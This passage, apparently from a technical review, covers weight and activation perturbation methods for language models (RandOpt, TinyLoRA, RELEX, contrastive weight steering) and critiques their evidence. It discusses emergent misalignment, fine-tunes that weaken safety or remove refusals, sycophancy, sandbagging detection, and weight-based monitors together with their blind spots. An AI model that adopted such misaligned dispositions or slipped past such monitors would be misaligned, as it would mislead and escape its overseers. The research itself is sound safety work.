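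### The linearity score

To measure how much of the behaviour remained after the conversion, the author ran each adapted model on the 96 test prompts and gave its answers and the original model's to Gemini 2.5 Flash in six random batches. For each batch, Gemini summarised how the behaviour had shifted, with phrases like "more assertive" or "avoids pleasantries". The author then replaced the adapters with the extracted vector and repeated the process, which gave six more summaries.

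A model can change in several ways at once and the summaries come in no particular order, so the author had to work out which summaries to compare. They computed the cosine similarity between every adapter summary and every vector summary, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. The linearity score is that total, normalised.

For example, suppose adapter summary 1 has a similarity of 0.9 to vector summary 1 and 0.8 to vector summary 2, while adapter summary 2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 to the same two vector summaries. Taking the best single match first pairs adapter summary 1 with vector summary 1. The remaining pair has a similarity of 0.3, so the total is 1.2. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs adapter summary 1 with vector summary 2 and adapter summary 2 with vector summary 1, for a total of 1.6 and an average of 0.8.

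The 20 scores ran from about 0.71 to about 0.86, but they are hard to interpret because the author gives no score for unrelated pairs, such as the adapters from one run and the vector from another. The same model wrote all the summaries, and each briefly describes how one chatbot's answers differ from another's, so they probably resemble one another whatever the behaviour. The matching raises the score further, because it picks the best of 720 possible pairings. If unrelated pairs typically scored 0.7, a score of 0.71 would mean that almost nothing had survived.

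The author already had everything needed for this baseline. Scoring each set of adapters against the other 19 vectors would have shown how closely they match by chance. The author also did not test whether separate searches find the same behaviours. Comparing the adapter summaries from different runs would have given a first indication.

The summaries also contain little information about the sample-to-sample variation that Braun found in steering vectors. A vector that makes half the answers more assertive could get the same summary, "more assertive", as adapters that do so for all of them.

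### Five successes, three of them clean

The author counts the five highest-scoring vectors as successes, a rate of 25%, but describes only three of them as cleanly steerable. One makes the model ask follow-up questions, one makes it preachy, and one makes it more empathetic. The author did not set a threshold beforehand to separate these five from the rest.

Gemini labelled the fourth vector "adds a third character to the conversation". Subtracting the vector instead of adding it reliably made the model write alliterative, poetic text. The author suspects that the vector combines a small amount of the extra-character direction with a large negative amount of an alliteration direction. This could explain why adding the vector shows only the extra character, since ordinary prose contains little alliteration to remove. The author has not yet tested this idea. One test would be to compute an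 alliteration vector separately, from texts with and without alliteration, and check whether it and the fourth vector point in opposite directions.

The fifth vector made the model reveal that it was an AI more often than the original did. The adapters had the same effect, but the author concedes that this vector did not generalise well and suspects that the training data was the cause. The author did not have time to try other datasets. The test prompts were new but drew on the same scenarios as the training prompts, so even the successful vectors were tested little outside those scenarios.

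For the follow-up-question vector, the author counted question marks in the test answers. The count rose with the scale and was above the original model's at scale 1. At scale 7, the model sometimes rambled through a continuous stream of questions without using question marks, so even a simple count can miss the behaviour it is supposed to measure. This is still the best of the three tests because it does not rely on another model's judgement.

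The empathy test used 28 prompts that called for no empathy, a moderate amount or a lot. Gemini compared the original and steered answers blind and chose the more empathetic one. The preachiness test worked the same way. Blinding prevented Gemini from favouring answers because they were steered, but Gemini had also written the descriptions of the behaviours, so an error about what a vector did could affect both the descriptions and the comparisons.

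All three vectors worked over a similar range of scales. Beyond a scale of about 4, the text deteriorated, and Gemini rated the steered answers below the original ones even for the trait the vector was meant to strengthen. The vectors came from the same model, data and training settings, so they may well have had similar lengths. If so, the same multiplier would push the model about equally far with each vector, which would help explain the similar range.

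Anthropic found a similar "sweet spot" in Claude 3 Sonnet, shared by all 29 features it tested. These features were directions related to social biases and political ideologies, identified with dictionary learning, a technique for finding many interpretable directions in the residual stream. Anthropic checked for damage to the model using its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. This measures loss of general ability separately from the strength of the trait, which a rating of how empathetic garbled text sounds cannot do.

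The author was surprised that an unsupervised search found steerable concepts at all, and takes the 25% rate to suggest that activation space is dense with linear behaviours. One model and one set of prompts are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The three clean vectors also concern conversational manner, which chat models already vary between answers. The loss may favour such changes because it sums differences over every token, and a new tone alters far more tokens than a single changed fact. The author did not plant a hidden behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether this objective would be better than Mack's at finding a backdoor.

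### The rude adapter

One set of adapters made the model brash and rude in almost every answer. The vector extracted from them could not reproduce the rudeness, despite a linearity score of 0.80.

The score of 0.80 is in the upper half of the range, only 0.06 below the best score. The author regards it as low, and on that reading it was a correct warning. But a measure of how much behaviour survives should drop sharply when the most obvious trait disappears. The summaries may have matched on other changes, such as shorter or less formal answers, and this could have outweighed the missing rudeness.

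The result shows that a weight change can produce behaviour that its averaged steering vector does not. The author wonders whether some subtle forms of misalignment are "expressed non-linearly". A simpler possibility is that the adapters add different vectors at different tokens, depending on the input, and that averaging cancels the part that matters. It is also possible that the rudeness needs changes at many layers together.

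*Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* found a similar gap between adapters and steering vectors when the adapters were on a single layer, so the gap can appear without changes to many layers. Emergent misalignment is when a model misbehaves broadly after fine-tuning on narrow data, such as insecure code. A single-layer adapter was enough to produce it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Steering vectors extracted from such adapters partly reproduced the behaviour in the original model, and the post concludes that a steering vector at one layer does not capture the whole effect.

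Other adapters do reduce to a vector. *Interim Research Report Mechanisms of Awareness*, from which the misalignment post adapted its extraction method, examined models fine-tuned on choices between risky and safe options. Its discussion of what an adapter on layer 22 had learned is headed "It's Just A Steering Vector". Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about many published cases in which fine-tuning generalises surprisingly far. They also trained steering vectors from scratch on the same tasks, and these produced the surprising generalisation too.

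A better test of the rude adapter than averaging would be to train a single vector to match the rude model's output probabilities as closely as possible. The average's failure does not rule out other vectors. If the best trained vector still left the model polite, then probably no fixed vector at that layer could account for the rudeness.

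## Perturbations sampled or trained for a reward

When the reward is a task score, the searcher can judge a perturbation by counting correct answers, without reading the outputs to guess what the perturbation does. This makes a much cruder search possible. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) add random noise to all of a model's weights, measure the model's score, and start again with fresh noise, several thousand times.

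### RandOpt

The method, RandOpt, starts each trial with a seed, which it uses to generate one random number per weight from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It multiplies these numbers by a noise size σ, adds them to the pretrained weights, and scores the perturbed model on 200 training problems. After N trials, it keeps the K seeds with the best scores. To answer a new question, it runs all K perturbed models and takes the most common answer. In the main experiments, N is 5,000, K is 50, and σ is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. The selected models take almost no space to store, because each one's seed and σ are enough to recreate its noise.

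These perturbations have full rank because every weight gets its own random number. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ΔW has rank 4,096. Its size isn't negligible either. With σ = 0.002, it adds a random vector about 13% as long as the input to the matrix's output.

Mack's impression was that random steering vectors did nothing interesting at the scale where learned ones worked. RandOpt's success is compatible with this. RandOpt adds noise to every matrix at once and keeps only 1 sample in 100, and a person reading the outputs could easily miss a gain of a few correct answers.

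Gan and Isola measure how common useful perturbations are with the solution density δ(m), the probability that a random perturbation raises the score by at least m. They tested 500 perturbations of each instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, with σ = 0.005. On GSM8K, the share of perturbations that matched or beat the original model rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

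However, a perturbation with no real effect on ability would still match or beat the original about half the time, because some answers change by chance. Much of the rise may therefore occur only because large models tolerate noise that ruins small ones. The share of perturbations that gain at least five points is better evidence, and it also rises steadily with model size.

Gan and Isola also argue that the good perturbations are specialists. They ranked 500 perturbations on each of seven tasks and found that the rankings agreed less for larger models. But noisy scores could produce the same pattern. If most perturbations of a large model are about equally good, noise largely determines their ranking on each task, and the rankings will disagree even without specialists.

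### One evolution-strategies update

Evolution strategies, an older family of methods, also perturb the weights and need no gradients. They differ in what they do with the scores. In the notation of *Iterative RandOpt*, one update has four steps:

1. Draw n noise vectors ε₁ to εₙ, each with one number per weight.
2. Run the model with weights θ + σεᵢ for each i, and record the score Fᵢ.
3. Multiply each noise vector by its score and add up the results.
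4. Move the weights: θ ← θ + α/(nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where α is the learning rate.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, both zero, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.02. The noise vectors (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) score 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Their score-weighted sum is (0.2, 0), and multiplying it by 0.02/(4 × 0.1) gives a step of (0.01, 0). The second weight doesn't change because moving it in either direction gave the same score.

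Selecting the best sample would instead move the weights to (0.1, 0), one of the points already tried. This is harmless with two weights, but with billions, the best sample is almost entirely noise unrelated to its score, and selection keeps all of that noise. An evolution-strategies update averages over the samples, so the irrelevant noise tends to cancel, especially over many updates. RandOpt leaves the samples unchanged and averages their answers.

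In Gan and Isola's comparison, evolution strategies scored 30 perturbations in each of 167 steps, for a total of 5,010, almost the same number as RandOpt. But evolution strategies must finish each step before starting the next, whereas RandOpt can run all its trials at the same time. On a cluster of 200 GPUs, RandOpt ran 2,000 trials with a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model in 3.2 minutes.

### Comparison with PPO and GRPO

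PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods for language models that use gradients to make higher-reward answers more likely. PPO trains a second network to estimate the reward the model can expect, while GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question.

Gan and Isola tested six models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks: four sets of maths problems, Python programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. RandOpt scored higher than both PPO and GRPO in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and task. On Countdown, OLMo3-7B-Instruct's score rose from 64.8% to 85.0% with RandOpt, compared with 69.0% with PPO and 68.5% with GRPO. On the chemistry task, the same model scored 43.0% with RandOpt and 51.0% with GRPO.

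The methods were meant to use equal training compute, but by the paper's formulas and settings, PPO used only about half as much as RandOpt. The gradient methods may also have had poor settings in some cases. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B stayed at its starting score of about 10% with the gradient methods, but reached 60.3% with evolution strategies and 63.6% with RandOpt.

A bigger difference is that RandOpt runs 50 models for every answer, while the other methods run one. Gan and Isola acknowledge this and also tested evolution strategies with a vote over 50 answers, which beat RandOpt in 26 of the 42 cases and tied in one. For OLMo on Countdown, voting raised PPO and GRPO to about 79%, still below RandOpt. Gan and Isola take RandOpt's success as a sign that the search method matters little after good pretraining, and they do not present RandOpt as the superior method.

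Most of RandOpt's gain depends on the vote. In *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026) report average scores across 25 model-task pairs of 41.9% for the original models, 43.5% for the single best perturbation and 56.3% for the vote of 50. Gan and Isola had described a substantial boost from a single perturbation of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Zhang and colleagues found that a single perturbation raised this model's GSM8K score only from 58.8% to 59.1%. Zhang and colleagues used somewhat smaller noise sizes, which may explain part of the difference. Luck probably matters too, since the best of 5,000 scores on 200 problems is partly due to chance.

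To avoid running 50 models, Gan and Isola had the best perturbed models write 25,000 solutions to 500 training problems, kept the solutions to the harder problems, and fine-tuned the original model on them. On GSM8K, this took Qwen2.5-3B from 79.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the vote. *Iterative RandOpt* repeats the cycle from the new model. After four rounds, OLMo-3-7B reached 92.87% on GSM8K, while evolution strategies levelled off just below 89% with the same compute. The post also claims an advantage over PPO and GRPO, but its results plot includes only evolution strategies for comparison. Fine-tuning uses gradients, so these improvements don't come from random perturbations alone.

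### Noise in the weights as a form of exploration

Reinforcement learning needs some randomness to find better behaviour. PPO and GRPO get it by sampling each token. Parameter-space noise changes the weights once and keeps them fixed for the whole answer, so each score evaluates one consistent variant of the model. Gan and Isola cite earlier work in which step-by-step random search over weights was competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning on control problems.

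Noise of this kind can also be used to study a model during ordinary training. In *RLVR Reward Landscape*, Adewuyi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO to sort names and saved the model every ten steps. Around each saved version, Adewuyi tested 441 perturbed models on a grid spanned by two random weight directions. By step 10, perturbed models tended to earn less reward the more their outputs differed from those of the saved version. If this holds generally, GRPO soon comes down to small refinements near the current model. The work is a draft covering one small model and one task, and in an early attempt on GSM8K, most perturbations of the same size earned no reward. This fits Gan and Isola's finding that no perturbation of the same model matched the original on GSM8K.

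### Do the rewarded perturbations have anything in common?

If good perturbations share some structure, a single weight change might replace the vote. Zhang and colleagues point out that comparing perturbations in pairs cannot reveal this, because independent random vectors in billions of dimensions are almost orthogonal whether or not they earn a reward, so they compared groups instead. For each of the 25 model-task pairs, they took the 50 highest-scoring perturbations and kept a few thousand entries of each. They split the 50 randomly into two halves and repeated the split 20 times.

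They first compared the halves by the cosine similarity of their reward-weighted averages, which was reliably above zero in only 10 of the 25 pairs. They then measured the subspace overlap between the main directions of variation in each half and subtracted the overlap expected of two random subspaces. The result was reliably positive in all 25 pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the useful perturbations share a low-rank structure but usually no single direction. "Low-rank" here means that the group varies along a few common directions, although each ΔW is still full-rank.

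The result needs a control that they do not report. The expected overlap of random subspaces assumes that the noise is spread evenly over the entries they kept. Any unevenness common to all the samples would raise the overlap between the halves, whatever the rewards. Running the same test with shuffled rewards, or on 50 perturbations picked without regard to score, would show whether the overlap depends on the rewards. All 20 splits reuse the same 50 perturbations, so their confidence bounds describe only the variation between splits, and a fresh set of perturbations could behave differently.

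CoRP, their method for merging the perturbations, starts from 500 samples. It averages the better ones, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A second pass gives more weight to perturbations that point along this average and less to those with a large component at right angles to it. CoRP accepts the merged change only if it also helps on training problems not used to construct it, and otherwise returns the original model. After accepting a change, it can search again nearby.

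The second pass is meant to measure how compatible the perturbations are, but it can hardly do so because they are almost orthogonal to one another. Each perturbation aligns with the average almost entirely through its own contribution to it. Its alignment therefore depends mainly on its own score and noise size, and its orthogonal component depends mainly on its noise size. The reweighting may still be useful for some other reason.

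CoRP averaged 50.0% with one model run per answer, 8.1 points above the original models and slightly above GRPO's 48.8%. It beat the single best perturbation in 24 of the 25 pairs and used 14.6% of RandOpt's training compute. On four pairs, Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler merges. Plain reward-weighted averaging changed accuracy by −0.73 to +1.24 points, while CoRP raised it by 0.77 to 4.38 points.

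Another simple merge tests the claim of shared structure by projecting the average perturbation onto the shared subspace. If the useful part of the perturbations lay in that subspace, the projection should preserve the gain and remove noise. In three of the four pairs, the projected average did worse than the plain one. Zhang and colleagues reply that the subspace estimate is noisy with so few samples and that projection ignores each perturbation's reward. Both could be true, but the experiment still doesn't support the idea that the shared directions are the ones that help.

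### Thirteen trained numbers

TinyLoRA, the method with which Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, uses gradients and GRPO. It takes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, keeps the r strongest pairs of read and write directions, and adds

ΔW = U · S · (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) · Vᵀ

V holds the read directions, U the write directions and S their strengths. Each P is a small random matrix that determines which read directions feed which write directions. The method fixes all of these before training and learns only the numbers v, which several weight matrices can share.

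The sizes that Morris and colleagues report for the seven-billion-parameter model suggest that up to 16 matrices shared each of the 13 numbers. The model has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, for a total of 196, which is one of the sizes they tested. With up to 16 matrices sharing a number, 13 numbers are enough. If so, each number only scales a weight direction that the method chose at random from among the matrices' strongest components. Even a single number for the whole model raised GSM8K accuracy by about four points.

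This fits well with RandOpt. In both cases, the directions were random, and the reward was used only to choose among them or to set how far to move along them. Although the runs trained few numbers, they still made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four sampled answers per problem.

The training objective made a large difference. Training 13 parameters raised the model's score from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, and to 83% with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. In supervised fine-tuning, it has to reproduce every token of the solutions, including wording unrelated to the maths. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and learns only whether each was right, which is at most one bit per answer.

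### RELEX and the path of a training run

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, studied how weights move during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the answers. They trained three Qwen models with GRPO on competition maths for 500 steps and saved the weights after every step. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the original from every saved version and found the single direction that best accounted for the differences. Keeping only the movement along these directions preserved nearly all the gain in accuracy.

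The distance travelled along the direction also grew almost linearly. Their method, RELEX, uses this to skip most of the training. It finds the direction from the first 15 to 20% of the steps, fits a line to the distances, and extends it. The extended models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% on the MATH test problems, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training.

Wei and colleagues call these updates rank-1 in the sense that each weight matrix moved roughly along a line. The direction of that line has as many entries as the weight matrix and, as a matrix, can have any rank. The result therefore doesn't show that a rank-one perturbation, with a single read direction and a single write direction, would be enough.

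A random walk would also look fairly simple by these measures. If the weights took 500 independent random steps in a very high-dimensional space, the main direction would account for about 81% of the total squared distance from the start, and a straight line would fit the movement along it with an R² of about 0.96. Wei and colleagues found an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. The straight lines alone are therefore weak evidence of anything special about reinforcement learning. The accuracy scores are much stronger evidence, because extending a random walk would not make a model better at maths.

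Wei and colleagues think the projection works by removing the random part of the updates. In line with this, keeping five or ten directions instead of one lowered scores, though only by about a point and on one model. Fitting the path of one run also doesn't show whether a run with a different seed would move in the same direction.

### Was the ability already there?

The methods differ in how much the reward can add to what the model could already do, so such results may not show that the model already had the ability and needed only a small change to use it.

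| Method | What the reward determines | Resulting change | Model runs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandOpt | Which 50 of 5,000 seeds to keep | 50 separate full-rank perturbations | 50 |
| Evolution strategies | How much each noise vector counts | One full-rank perturbation | 1 |
| CoRP | How much each of 500 noise vectors counts, before any further search | One full-rank perturbation | 1 |
| TinyLoRA | 13 numbers | Low-rank perturbations along fixed directions | 1 |
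| RELEX | The early part of an ordinary training run | One direction per matrix, of any rank | 1 |

RandOpt and TinyLoRA add very little information to the pretrained model. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, too little to store one worked solution, and RandOpt's choice of 50 seeds out of 5,000 conveys about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. Whatever else the improved model needs to solve the problems must come from the pretrained weights. This argument doesn't extend to RELEX, whose directions contain billions of numbers learned in training.

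Gan and Isola's controls support this. When they applied RandOpt to untrained networks, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. They also tested a small network that continues curves. When it had been trained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, its randomly perturbed copies continued a given line in many different ways, some of them nearly right. Without pretraining, none of the perturbed copies worked, and after training on lines alone, there was nothing left to improve. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Gan and Isola say that good perturbations are rare in "smaller or insufficiently trained models", so a large model also needs enough training.

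But the skill that was "already there" could be formatting answers rather than reasoning. Gan and Isola checked how much of RandOpt's gain on GSM8K came from putting the answer in the required format. With Qwen2.5-3B, the vote got 86.7% of the problems right. On 19.0% of all the problems, the original model had found the right answer but written it in a form the strict checker rejected. On another 12.3%, its answer had been wrong. So about three fifths of the improvement came from formatting. Gan and Isola accept this, and add that much of GRPO's gain came from formatting too.

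The 12.3% also includes problems that the original model might have solved on another attempt. A vote over 50 answers from the original model is a fairer comparison. It reached 82.5% on GSM8K, while RandOpt reached 87.1% in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues broke down the results similarly for CoRP, which gives a single answer, and found that it clearly corrected wrong answers on Countdown and on olympiad problems.

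Formatting may also account for much of the TinyLoRA result. Morris and colleagues report two GSM8K scores for the model before training: 76%, and 88.2%, which they took from another group's evaluation. With 13 trained numbers, the model reached 91% in the first set of experiments and 91.8% in the second, so the gain is either 15 points or less than 4. On MATH-500, a harder set, the model scored 64.6% before training, 74.6% with 13 trained numbers and 78.2% with all the weights trained. The first and last of these figures also come from the other group.

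Selecting perturbations on the problems later used to report the result would inflate the scores further. RandOpt avoids this by selecting on training problems. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař ran an independent check with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown under similarly strict rules, comparing the best of the full noise samples with a search restricted to a few fixed directions. The restricted search did better in two of the four parts of the audit and worse in the other two. Choosing by test score gave stronger results, but this is impossible in practice. Lžičař concludes that the good perturbations around a model may be plentiful but hard to pick out, and found no evidence of a unique core that the reward uncovers.

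Another possibility is that someone had trained the model to hide its ability, and the noise revealed it. Tice and colleagues (2025) had proposed using noise to detect this behaviour, known as sandbagging. Gan and Isola reply that RandOpt also improved the OLMo3-7B base model, whose training data and procedure are public and include no training to hide ability. Its score rose from 78.5% to 85.0% on GSM8K and from 9.8% to 30.2% on Countdown.

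Results also depend on the model family. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Llama at every size, and note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, a small change might be bringing back familiar solutions. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that even random or wrong rewards can sometimes improve a model. Gan and Isola's partial explanation is that where most random perturbations help, a push in the wrong direction may also help. An improvement on such a model is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the reward. RandOpt has broader support than RELEX because it also worked on Llama and OLMo, while all three RELEX models were Qwen models.

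In 2001, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found that random guessing solved several benchmarks of the time, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy. Gan and Isola attribute their own results to pretraining, but an easy benchmark may also be part of the explanation, at least for GSM8K, where the stronger models started at around 80%. They leave open how far this kind of search can take a model beyond what it could already do. Accuracy levelled off as they increased the number of samples and the size of the model, and they suggest that further progress might require moving well away from the pretrained weights, where random guessing may stop working.

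## Directions taken from small fine-tunes on a named behaviour

Some behaviours are easy to name but hard to score. No answer key shows how sycophantic a reply is, meaning how far it flatters users or agrees with them regardless of the facts. But an experimenter can write an instruction that produces sycophantic replies, fine-tune a copy of the model on them, and see how the weights changed. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, turn this into a method they call contrastive weight steering. It has four steps:

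1. Ask the model simple questions under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that calls for the behaviour, and save the answers. Do the same with a system prompt that calls for the opposite.
2. Take out the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, so that it learns to behave this way unprompted.
3. Subtract the weights of one copy from those of the other: w = θ₊ − θ₋.
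4. Add R·w to the original model, or to another model fine-tuned from it. A positive R strengthens the behaviour and a negative R weakens it.

Fierro and Roger trained LoRA adapters rather than all the weights, because adapters worked better in their monitoring tests. An adapter's factors are not unique, so the subtraction has to use the full products B·Aᵀ. The rank of w can be as high as the sum of the two adapters' ranks.

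### What the subtraction cancels

Let θ₀ be the original weights, and let τ₊ = θ₊ − θ₀ and τ₋ = θ₋ − θ₀ be the changes from the two fine-tunes. Each change can be split into three parts:

τ₊ = s + b₊ + e₊

τ₋ = s + b₋ + e₋

Here s is what both copies learn, such as the format of the answers and the subject of the questions. The b terms hold everything that differs systematically between the two sets of answers, and the e terms are accidents of each training run. Subtracting gives

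w = τ₊ − τ₋ = (b₊ − b₋) + (e₊ − e₋)

Subtracting one fine-tune from the other cancels the shared part, s, provided both copies learned it equally well. The accidents remain, and if they are independent and equally large, their difference is about 1.4 times as large as either one. Subtraction works well when the two fine-tunes push equally far in opposite directions, because the b part then doubles. But if the original model already behaves like the opposite examples, the second fine-tune learns little about the behaviour, and subtracting it removes s but adds noise.

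A bigger difficulty is that b contains more than the named behaviour. Suppose three numbers describe a weight change: one for answer format, one for sycophancy and one for answer length. If the sycophantic answers are also longer, fine-tuning on them might give (3,2,1), and fine-tuning on the non-sycophantic answers might give (3,−2,−1). Subtracting the second from the first gives w = (0,4,2). This removes the format change but keeps the length change, so adding w will make the model both more sycophantic and more long-winded.

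Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran into this kind of problem with real data in *An Emergent Mirage*. They had GPT-4o write safe counterparts to a set of risky financial advice, and only later noticed that the safe answers were much longer. They trained on the two sets in turn rather than subtracting weights, but a weight direction taken from the same pairs would have partly reflected answer length.

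Fine-tunes that produce different behaviour can still change the weights in similar ways. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compares the weight changes from a fine-tune that weakens Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's safety behaviour with those from a matched benign fine-tune. Over all entries of one kind of attention matrix, the two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.62. The safety-weakening change was closer to that of an openly harmful fine-tune than the benign change was, and this gap was wider on the 5% of entries where the safety-weakening and benign changes were furthest apart.

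### Sycophancy, misalignment and lost refusals

Fierro and Roger designed the method for cases where people can judge a model's behaviour only in simple situations, so the important test is whether w works in situations unlike the training questions. They compared the method with persona vectors, steering vectors computed from differences in average activations.

Activation steering was surprisingly weak on sycophancy tests that differed more from the training questions than earlier evaluations did. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the model's claims and not just its tone. In another experiment, a model was fine-tuned on arithmetic problems in which the user always suggested the right answer. In the test problems the user's answer was always wrong, so a model that had learned to agree with the user would fail. Subtracting the sycophancy direction partly undid this tendency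 to agree while keeping the gains from fine-tuning.

To test misalignment, models were steered with a direction for "evil" and asked to choose between ethical and unethical actions. When the models had to choose immediately, activation steering generalized less well than weight steering. When they could reason first, the results depended heavily on the exact format, but activation steering produced final choices that contradicted the preceding reasoning more often than weight steering did.

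Training a model never to refuse school maths problems can also make it answer harmful requests phrased as maths problems. In a third experiment, Fierro and Roger built a refusal direction from a narrow set of flagrantly harmful questions and added it to a model trained this way. This restored some refusals of the disguised requests, whereas activation steering based on the same data did not. However, mixing the refusal examples into the maths training also generalised surprisingly far, so an experimenter who controls the training may not need the direction.

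Fierro and Roger report that weight steering controlled behaviour more strongly than activation steering before the model's general abilities declined. They checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which can detect lost knowledge but would probably miss changes such as longer or blander answers. They also tried only one kind of activation steering.

That last limit affects the comparison because the two methods differ in how they produce a direction as well as where they intervene. The weight direction came from gradient descent, while a persona vector is an average computed without training. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measures how much training alone can contribute by comparing extracted steering vectors with a trained one across 9 behaviours and 18 models. The trained vector scored 0.68 and the best extracted one 0.17, even though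 choosing the best of six extraction variants on the test questions favoured extraction. Extraction was almost as good as training for answering in bullet points (0.88 against 0.89), but no better than the unsteered model for answering in French or like a pirate.

Trained interventions on activations can also match weight adapters. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), small trained modules that shift the activations after each block scored 11.00% on a test of instruction following, against 10.52% for LoRA. In a reinforcement learning test, they beat LoRA by up to 3.2% with a thirteenth of the trained parameters. Some of weight steering's advantage may therefore come from training rather than from changing the weights. Separating the two would require training a steering vector on the same narrow examples and testing it on the same distant questions.

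*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives another reason for caution about removing traits through the weights. It identifies a few directions in a model's activations that are present before any harmful fine-tuning. Projecting these directions out of the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to the untouched model caused it. But applying the same projection to the weights had no effect, and none of the weight edits tried after training removed the disposition. Those edits all relied on the same set of directions, and the paper proposes another kind of edit that might still succeed. The result also comes from only one model and does not rule out contrastive weight steering.

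### Using a weight direction to monitor training

An auditor can also use a weight direction to check a fine-tuned model without having to find a prompt on which it misbehaves. The auditor computes the cosine similarity between the change in weights from fine-tuning, τ, and the "evil" direction, w. A high value suggests that fine-tuning has moved the model towards that trait.

In the toy case above, a benign fine-tune that changes only the format, (3,0,0), has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the unsubtracted change, (3,2,1), which would be a serious false alarm. Its similarity to w is zero. A fine-tune that also increases sycophancy, (3,2,0), has a similarity of 0.50 to w. But a benign fine-tune on long answers, (3,0,3), has a similarity of 0.32 to w, so any component the subtraction fails to cancel can still cause false alarms.

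Fierro and Roger tested this on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. They built two versions of the "evil" direction, one from other datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and one from answers to personality questions. The personality questions are the harder test because they have little in common with training data such as insecure code. With a few odd exceptions, similarity to the "evil" direction separated fine-tunes on misaligning datasets from those on control datasets.

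They describe this evidence as preliminary and doubt that a developer could do much with a single, possibly unreliable number. The detector would also miss misalignment that a model reasons its way into during use if no training had encouraged a bad persona. Since people chose the examples that define "evil", the detector may respond only to the kinds of misalignment people can recognise.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses several other weight-only detectors as baselines. The simplest measures the size of the weight change, regardless of direction. Another computes ten statistics from the change and passes them to a classifier trained on labelled examples of fine-tuned models. Contrastive weight steering needs only a pair of fine-tunes for each trait, but someone has to name the trait first.

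### A rank-one adapter for reasoning

A researcher can make one fine-tune small enough to inspect its parts, instead of subtracting two fine-tunes. A rank-one adapter's weight update determines its read and write directions except for their size and sign, and the adapter's activity at each token is a single number.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used a rank-one adapter to study how a model learns to reason at length. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to work through problems before answering. The adapter adds a separate rank-one perturbation to each of the seven weight matrices in every layer, 448 in total. Together, these perturbations have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

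| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tune | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The percentages in the last column are less precise than they look. These benchmarks have 30, 500 and 198 questions, so the full fine-tune beat the adapter by about three, six and two questions. A second training run could easily change the recovered share by many points. The general finding that the adapter recovered most of the gain is much more reliable than any of the three percentages.

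For each of the 448 components, Ward and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the 64 passages on which the component was most active and asked for a short description of what it responds to. One component responds to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often use to start correcting themselves. Another responds to single-letter variables and exponents. GPT-5-mini classified 22% of the components as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. The components responded more often than those neurons to mathematical symbols, problem instructions and phrases that organise an argument.

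Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large set, on all 448 activations at once. Of its roughly 2,000 features, 62% had one clear meaning. This suggests that the useful units are often combinations of components rather than single components. However, a language model both wrote and graded the feature descriptions, and the researchers suspect that such methods often miss a feature's true role.

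Most of the adapter's effect came from its MLP components. The model still outperformed the original after the attention components were removed, but without the MLP components it did poorly on all three benchmarks and fell below the original on one.

Ward and colleagues also tried to steer the model with the extracted directions, to show that each has its own effect. They call the results inconclusive. Noticeable effects appeared only at more than 50 times the normal activation size, when the model tended to backtrack, writing "Wait" and similar words. Backtracking is a reasoning habit, but it may not show that the steering partly worked, because such a large push could disrupt the model in many ways, and they report no comparison with random directions of the same size.

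### Why the whole adapter can work when a write direction does not

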